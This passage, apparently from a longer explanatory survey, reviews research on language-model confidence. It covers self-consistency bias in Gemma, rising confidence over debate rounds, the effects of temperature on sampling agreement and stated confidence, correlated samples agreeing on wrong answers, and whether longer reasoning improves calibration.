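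The same instruction made Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol less accurate when the reports were independent, because they followed it and discarded real evidence. A general rule to ignore repetition isn't a safe fix, since reports that agree may each be informative. Ordinary prompts also rarely specify which documents share a source, so a model that handles dependence perfectly when told about it might still miss it in a set of search results.

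### Seeing its own earlier answer

In a conversation, the repeated text in a model's input is often its own earlier answer. That answer adds no new evidence about the question, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence was higher for answers that the prompt presented as the model's own.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* examines this question in Gemma 3 12B. The researchers asked the model to choose between two latitudes for a city and measured its confidence by calibrated token probability. They then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx." Hiding the answer wouldn't work on people, who remember what they have said. The second prompt could also include advice from a fictional second model, with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100%.

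When the first answer was visible, Gemma changed its mind 13.1% of the time, compared with 32.5% when it was hidden. With a visible answer and no advice, it never changed its mind. The researchers also calculated how confident an ideal reasoner would be, given Gemma's initial confidence and the advice. The table shows how far Gemma's actual confidence in its first answer was above or below that level, in percentage points:

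| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees with the first answer | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees with the first answer | −30 | +9 |

Seeing its first answer raised Gemma's confidence by 21 points when nothing else had changed. When that answer was hidden and an adviser disagreed with it, Gemma's confidence fell 2.58 times as far as it should have. For instance, if Gemma starts out 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to about 63%. A drop 2.58 times as large would take it to about 37%. Even disagreement from an adviser with 50% accuracy, no better than guessing on a two-option question, led Gemma to abandon about half the answers in which it had been 77% confident.

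When Gemma can see its answer and the advice opposes it, the two errors partly cancel, leaving Gemma only 9 points too confident. Its confidence then looks reasonable, even though it isn't a good response to the evidence. Kumaran, Fleming, Markeeva and their coauthors describe the two tendencies as competing biases in the version of this work published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

#### Is it only repetition?

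Three further experiments count against the idea that Gemma sticks with a visible answer because text reinforces itself, with the model copying what is already in the prompt. In the first, Gemma had to pick the even number from a pair, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time but its real answer only 8.8% of the time. Whether it kept an answer therefore depended on whether the answer fit the question, although it still kept a plainly wrong answer in about a quarter of cases.

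The second experiment used invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt. Gemma's bias against changing a visible answer was about as strong as before, so the bias doesn't depend on whether the facts come from the weights or the prompt.

In the third, the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. Gemma then changed its answer 33.2% of the time, about the same as when the answer was hidden (31.3%). If copying were responsible for the increase in confidence, the visible answer should have had a similar effect whoever gave it. Instead, the increase depends on whose answer it appears to be. The researchers conclude that Gemma has a drive to be consistent with itself. A simpler possibility is that Gemma learned from its training text that speakers usually stand by what they have said.

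Asking a model to reconsider can make it less likely to keep its earlier answer. Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked three models to answer reasoning questions and then to "think again carefully." GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 often changed their answers, and they abandoned so many correct ones that their accuracy fell. GPT-4o mostly kept its answers. How often the models changed their answers also depended on the wording of the request.

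The models' stated confidence did little to predict whether they would change an answer when asked to think again. On a set of logic questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo rated every answer at 100, and Mistral rated 79% of its answers at 100 and the rest at 95. GPT-4 Turbo could therefore claim complete confidence in an answer that it would drop after a mild prompt. These are old models, but the result shows that a model with high stated confidence won't necessarily keep its answer. The request to think again may also hint that the first answer was wrong, in which case the models were reacting to apparent criticism.

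### Confidence over the rounds of a debate

Longer exchanges give a model more of its own text to read. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates on six policy questions between pairs drawn from ten models. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each of its speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100.

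Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' chances of winning should add up to 100%, for an average of 50%. The models' average confidence was 72.9% before they saw any opposing arguments and rose to 83.3% by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with at least 75% confidence.

Each model had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's, which might justify some early optimism but doesn't explain the increase in confidence. At the opening, a model had seen one speech of its own and none of its opponent's. By the end, it had seen three of its own and two of its opponent's, so its information was more balanced and its confidence should have moved toward 50%.

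Differences in skill don't explain the increase either. When models debated copies of themselves and were told that their opponent was equally capable, average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When they were also told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, it rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Most of that rise came between the opening and the rebuttal, and the change after that wasn't statistically significant. Starting averages for individual models ranged from 36% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for GPT-4o mini, so some of the rise may come from unusually low ratings moving back toward the stated odds.

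The debates don't isolate repetition, because each speech can add new arguments. A model might also gain confidence because it finds its own rebuttal convincing, or because its role is to argue that it is right. Prasad and Nguyen's results are consistent with Gemma's tendency to stick to its own answers. But a model can't determine who will win a debate from a stored fact, so the results are weak evidence of how a long conversation would affect confidence in something like the Boardwalk answer.

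## Which measures of confidence change with decoding settings?

A user can also repeat a question in separate conversations, where the model doesn't have access to its earlier answers. How often the answers agree depends partly on the decoding settings, which control how the model uses its probabilities to pick words. A developer can change these settings without retraining the model or editing the prompt. This doesn't change the model's stored information, so a good measure of that information should stay about the same.

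### How temperature works

For each possible next token, a model computes a score, z. The temperature, T, divides every score before the model converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At a temperature of 1, the model uses the probabilities it learned in training. Lowering the temperature widens the differences between token scores, which makes likely tokens more likely, while raising it narrows those differences.

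Suppose a model answers the Boardwalk question with a single token, and gives "Oasis" a probability of 0.6 and "Blur" 0.4. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 has the same effect as raising both probabilities to the fifth power (because 1 / 0.2 = 5) and rescaling them to add up to 1. "Oasis" then has a probability of 0.88. The chance that five samples all agree rises from 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵, or about 9%, to 54%:

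| Temperature | "Oasis" | "Blur" | Chance that five samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 45% | 7% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% | 54% |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Greedy decoding, the limit of sampling as temperature approaches zero, always picks the most probable token. Sampling agreement is then always 100%, even if "Oasis" was only slightly more probable than "Blur", so it can't be used to rank answers. *Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) reports perfect consistency for three models under greedy decoding, but each question was run only once because a second run would have given the same answer.

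The effect of temperature on token probability depends on when the software records the probability. If it records the value before applying the temperature, "Oasis" has a probability of 0.6 at every setting. If it records the value afterward, the same answer appears to have a probability of 0.88 at a temperature of 0.2. On questions with two possible answers, this inflation doesn't change how answers rank by probability. An answer at 0.7 would rise to 0.99 and stay ahead of one that rose from 0.6 to 0.88.

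Stated confidence can also change with decoding settings, because the model samples the number too. Suppose a model outputs "95%" with a probability of 0.7 and "80%" with a probability of 0.3 at a temperature of 1, and each is a single token. Its average stated confidence is 90.5%. At a temperature of 0.2, it nearly always outputs "95%", and the average rises to 94.8%. This change is small compared with the jump in agreement, and the average would fall instead if "80%" were the more likely output.

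### Agreement fell by half while stated confidence stayed put

Sarfati and colleagues ran the clearest test, varying the temperature of their 8-billion-parameter forecasting model in ten steps from 0.2 to 2.0. At each step, the model answered each of 296 questions about news events ten times, reasoning in writing before each answer. The researchers measured agreement as the share of a question's ten answers that matched the most common one.

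| | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement | 66% | 30% |
| Different answers per question | 1.86 | 3.50 |
| Average stated confidence | about 50% | about 50% |
| Accuracy | about 37% | 33% |

Agreement fell steadily as temperature rose across the whole range. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of 37% up to 1.6, then dropped as the model began to produce malformed replies. Stated confidence stayed near 50% throughout, and its calibration changed little, with an ECE between 0.11 and 0.15.

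The temperature therefore determined whether agreement looked overconfident. Average agreement was 29 points above average accuracy at 0.2 and about 3 points below it at 2.0. The two averages must have matched at some setting in between, but a developer who found that setting would have learned nothing new about the model's knowledge.

The flat average seems unlikely to hide large changes that cancel out, because the relationship between stated confidence and accuracy had nearly the same shape at the four temperatures the researchers plotted. At each temperature, the model stated confidence above 90% for about 22% of its answers, and about 72% of those were right.

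As with reworded prompts, a confidence number that stays stable across decoding settings isn't necessarily based on stored information. The prompts usually included news articles, and accuracy was 86 to 94% when the articles mentioned the right answer, compared with 26 to 33% when they didn't. The model's confidence may have depended mostly on the articles rather than on information in its weights.

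#### Do other models behave the same way?

Yang and colleagues tested three models at their recommended temperatures and at half and a quarter of those values. They asked each model how likely it was to answer a question correctly, then estimated its success rate on that question from 100 attempts. The table gives their results for trivia questions at the highest and lowest temperatures. The last column gives the error from choosing a confidence at random between 0 and 100%.

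| Model | Temperature | Average success rate | Squared error of stated confidence | Squared error of random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.6 to 0.15 | 48.8% to 49.6% | 0.272 to 0.295 | 0.275 to 0.274 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.7 to 0.175 | 60.4% to 61.4% | 0.246 to 0.261 | 0.287 to 0.309 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.0 to 0.25 | 65.1% to 65.7% | 0.120 to 0.186 | 0.264 to 0.289 |

Average success rates hardly changed with temperature, and the questions that were easy or hard for the models mostly stayed the same. The error in stated confidence was also fairly stable in two models, but it rose by more than half in gpt-oss-20b.

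Part of that rise probably comes from changes in the success rates rather than in the stated numbers. At a low temperature, a model may almost always answer correctly a question it used to get right 70% of the time, and almost always miss one it used to get right 30% of the time. Success rates therefore move toward 0 and 100% even if their average stays the same, which makes moderate confidence look worse. The error of random confidence also rose for gpt-oss-20b, even though random numbers can't have become less informative. But it rose much less than the error of the model's stated confidence, so gpt-oss-20b remains a partial exception.

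In Grover's experiment, models answered arithmetic problems without stating their confidence. From greedy decoding to a temperature of 1, accuracy stayed at 30.1–30.4% for Mixtral and 11.5–12.1% for a small Qwen model. Only OLMoE, which had no post-training, got worse, falling from 5.8% to 3.8%. The average token probability of the answers fell as the temperature rose. Some of that fall would occur even if the software recorded probabilities before applying the temperature, because a higher temperature makes the model choose less likely tokens more often.

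Across these studies, a low temperature reliably inflates sampling agreement and can inflate token probability, but it mostly does not change average stated confidence. Prompt cues such as praise, by contrast, can raise stated confidence directly.

No single temperature makes agreement between samples trustworthy. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) had models decide which of two responses was better. They tried temperatures from 0 to 1.5 and between 5 and 30 samples, and got the best results with ten samples at 0.7. Even with those settings, agreement on one benchmark had an ECE of 0.198 for a Qwen model, where it was too low, and 0.182 for a Llama model fine-tuned as a judge, where it was too high.

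A model trained to state its own sampling agreement has the same problem, because its training targets depend on the temperature researchers used to collect the samples.

### Ten samples are not ten witnesses

Ten answers from one model saying that Oasis played at the Boardwalk are much weaker evidence than the matching memories of ten people who have never met, because an error in the model's weights can affect all ten answers.

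A standard statistical formula shows how much weaker. If n answers are equally accurate and the correlation between any two answers' errors is ρ, their average is only as informative as this number of independent answers:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ten samples and a correlation of 0.8, the effective number is 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2. Extra samples barely help, because the effective number can never exceed 1 / ρ, which is 1.25 here. A thousand samples would still be worth less than two independent answers. (Shao and colleagues weighted repeated reports somewhat differently, and their method discounts them slightly more.)

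Samples can be this highly correlated without influencing one another. Suppose a model gets half of a set of questions right 95% of the time and the other half right 5% of the time. Its samples on any one question are independent. Across the whole set, though, a right answer strongly suggests that the question is an easy one and that the next sample will also be right. The correlation is 0.45² / 0.25, or 0.81. Lowering the temperature pushes the two success rates further apart and the correlation closer to 1. With greedy decoding, the effective number of samples is exactly 1.

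Ten samples give a reasonable estimate of which answer the model prefers and how strongly, but they don't show whether that answer is right. Yang and colleagues compared agreement among 5, 10 and 20 samples with the models' success rates. More samples usually reduced the error, but with diminishing returns. On trivia questions, the error for gpt-oss-20b rose slightly, from 0.127 with 5 samples to 0.141 with 20. If the most common answer is wrong, extra samples only give a more precise estimate of how often the model gives it.

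#### When all fifty answers are wrong

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, examined how much wrong answers agree. They reanalyzed public data in which three GPT-4.1 models answered each question in batches of 50 samples. Some questions were multiple-choice science questions from GPQA Diamond, and others were competition mathematics problems from AIME, which have no listed options. The table shows how often the most common answer was right in the batches with the highest agreement, roughly the top fifth:

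| Model | Questions | Accuracy of single answers | Accuracy in the highest-agreement batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Science | 47% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | Mathematics | 12% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Science | 49% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Mathematics | 26% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Science | 39% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Mathematics | 16% | 59% |

High agreement was a useful sign that an answer was correct, especially in mathematics, where two wrong answers are less likely to match by chance, but it was far from conclusive. In the first row, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer all 50 times in 227 of its 450 batches, so the "top fifth" is really about half of the batches. The answer was wrong in about four out of ten of those unanimous batches.

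Nearly unanimous answers weren't always stable, either. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of batches in which GPT-4.1 mini answered the same science question. The most common answer differed between the two batches in 40% of pairs. Even when at least 98% of the answers in one batch agreed, the most common answer in the other batch was different 17% of the time. Fifty-three people each wrote their own prompts, so differences in wording may explain many of these reversals. Nobody recorded the temperature, so we can't tell how much of the agreement came from that setting.

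The main question was why samples with wrong answers agree so much. The model may simply be more likely to produce one particular wrong answer. If it gives that answer 70% of the time, about 70% of independent samples will agree on it. To test this, the researchers used other batches to estimate how often a model gave each wrong answer to a question, then simulated independent samples with those frequencies. They compared agreement in the simulations with agreement in real batches where the most common answer was wrong.

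For the GPT-4.1 models, the simulation reproduced 81 to 93% of the agreement on science questions and 59 to 78% in mathematics. In a more controlled experiment on five open Qwen and Gemma models, with a single prompt and a temperature of 0.7, it reproduced essentially all of the agreement in both subjects. A fixed bias toward one wrong answer is therefore enough to explain the agreement in the open models. The unexplained agreement in GPT-4.1 could reflect something about that model family, or it could come from the many different prompts, which may have shifted the bias toward different wrong answers in different batches. When the researchers allowed the bias to vary between batches, the simulation produced more agreement in mathematics than they had observed.

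A strong tendency toward a wrong answer also explains why majority voting can make a model less accurate. On a group of science questions that GPT-4.1 nano got right only about 13% of the time, voting lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points. Voting has much the same effect as lowering the temperature, since both replace varied answers with the model's most likely one.

None of this shows whether the preference comes from a memorized falsehood or a habit of guessing. Asking a different model is a better check than asking the same one again, but different models also make some of the same errors. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong.

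### Does more reasoning make confidence more reliable?

Developers can also set how much a model writes before it answers. A longer chain of reasoning might help the model retrieve a stored fact, or it might only make the model more likely to keep its first guess.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, argue for the second possibility. They introduced FermiEval, a set of rough estimation questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). Models had to give a range of powers of ten that would contain the answer with a stated level of confidence, such as 99%. On average, the 99% ranges contained the answer only 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty made little difference. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when prompted for 90% confidence and 64% when prompted for 99%.

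The proposed explanation is that a model uses only part of the range of answers that are possible given its information. If that part covers 65% of the probability, even an interval that spans the whole part will contain the right answer only about 65% of the time.

An appendix extends this idea to written reasoning and calls the result the "tunnel vision effect." Once a model has written down a line of reasoning, it treats its own text as given, which narrows the answers it goes on to consider. The measure of this narrowing is

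tunnel index = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the reasoning)

where H is entropy. Suppose that a model without reasoning gives "Oasis" 60% and "Blur" 40%. With reasoning, it talks itself into 95% for "Oasis" on 61% of attempts and 95% for "Blur" on the other 39%. Averaged over many attempts, the probabilities are still 60% and 40%, so the model has learned nothing about which band it was. But the entropy within each attempt has dropped from 0.67 to 0.20, for a tunnel index of 0.47, and someone who sees only one attempt will see a very confident model.

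Epstein and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest with greedy decoding, because the model then follows the same line of reasoning every time. Sampling several lines of reasoning and pooling the answers should recover the original 60% and 40%.

This account of how reasoning could inflate confidence is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their prompt limited replies to fewer than 256 tokens, and they didn't compare short reasoning with long. The index also can't distinguish tunnel vision from successful recall. If reasoning helped a model recall that Oasis played at the Boardwalk, the entropy would fall in the same way, but the added confidence would be justified. In experiments by Calderon's group, frontier models did recall more of their stored facts when they reasoned first.

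Sarfati and colleagues compared language models' immediate forecasts with forecasts made after reasoning. Their 32-billion-parameter model's immediate answer matched its most common reasoned answer on 67% of the main test questions. Reasoning concentrated more probability on the leading answer for about two-thirds of questions, but raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and settled on the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

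Reasoning appears to have narrowed the model's token probabilities, but its stated confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning. The forecasts depended heavily on articles in the prompt, and a model can't recall the result of an event that happened after it was trained. Reasoning therefore had less stored information to recover than it would on a question about the Boardwalk.

#### Exploring alternatives or building a case

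Two papers from 2025 reached opposite conclusions about whether longer reasoning makes stated confidence more reliable. In *Read Your Own Mind*, published in May, Podolak and Verma studied a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. When the model answered first and then rated its confidence, it was regularly overconfident, while a measure based on many sampled answers remained reliable. Making the model write a long chain of reasoning before answering made its stated confidence much more reliable, even on simple factual questions that don't normally require reasoning. They concluded that the model must explore alternative answers before it can report its uncertainty reliably.

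In August, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth reported in *Don't Think Twice!* that larger reasoning budgets worsened calibration by making models more overconfident. Letting a model search for evidence, by contrast, greatly improved its accuracy.

The tasks differ enough to explain much of the disagreement. Podolak and Verma asked the model about its own answers, while Lacombe and colleagues asked models to judge how confident human experts were in statements about climate and health. A model that is uncertain between two bands can detect this by writing down both, but reasoning cannot supply the experts' rating of a statement if the model never stored it. The model can then only construct an argument for one rating or another.

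The content of the reasoning probably matters more than its length. Listing several candidate answers is somewhat like drawing several samples within one reply, and can lead the model to lower its confidence if none stands out. Adding more support for the first candidate raises its confidence instead. Podolak and Verma found that a second model, shown only the written reasoning, could produce similar confidence ratings. The rating may therefore depend largely on the written reasoning, including how many alternatives it lists.

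In that case, temperature could affect stated confidence indirectly, because the model would tend to write out fewer alternatives at a lower setting. The forecasting sweep shows no sign of this. That model reasoned in writing at every temperature, and its average confidence stayed near 50% even as its answers went from mostly agreeing with each other to mostly differing.
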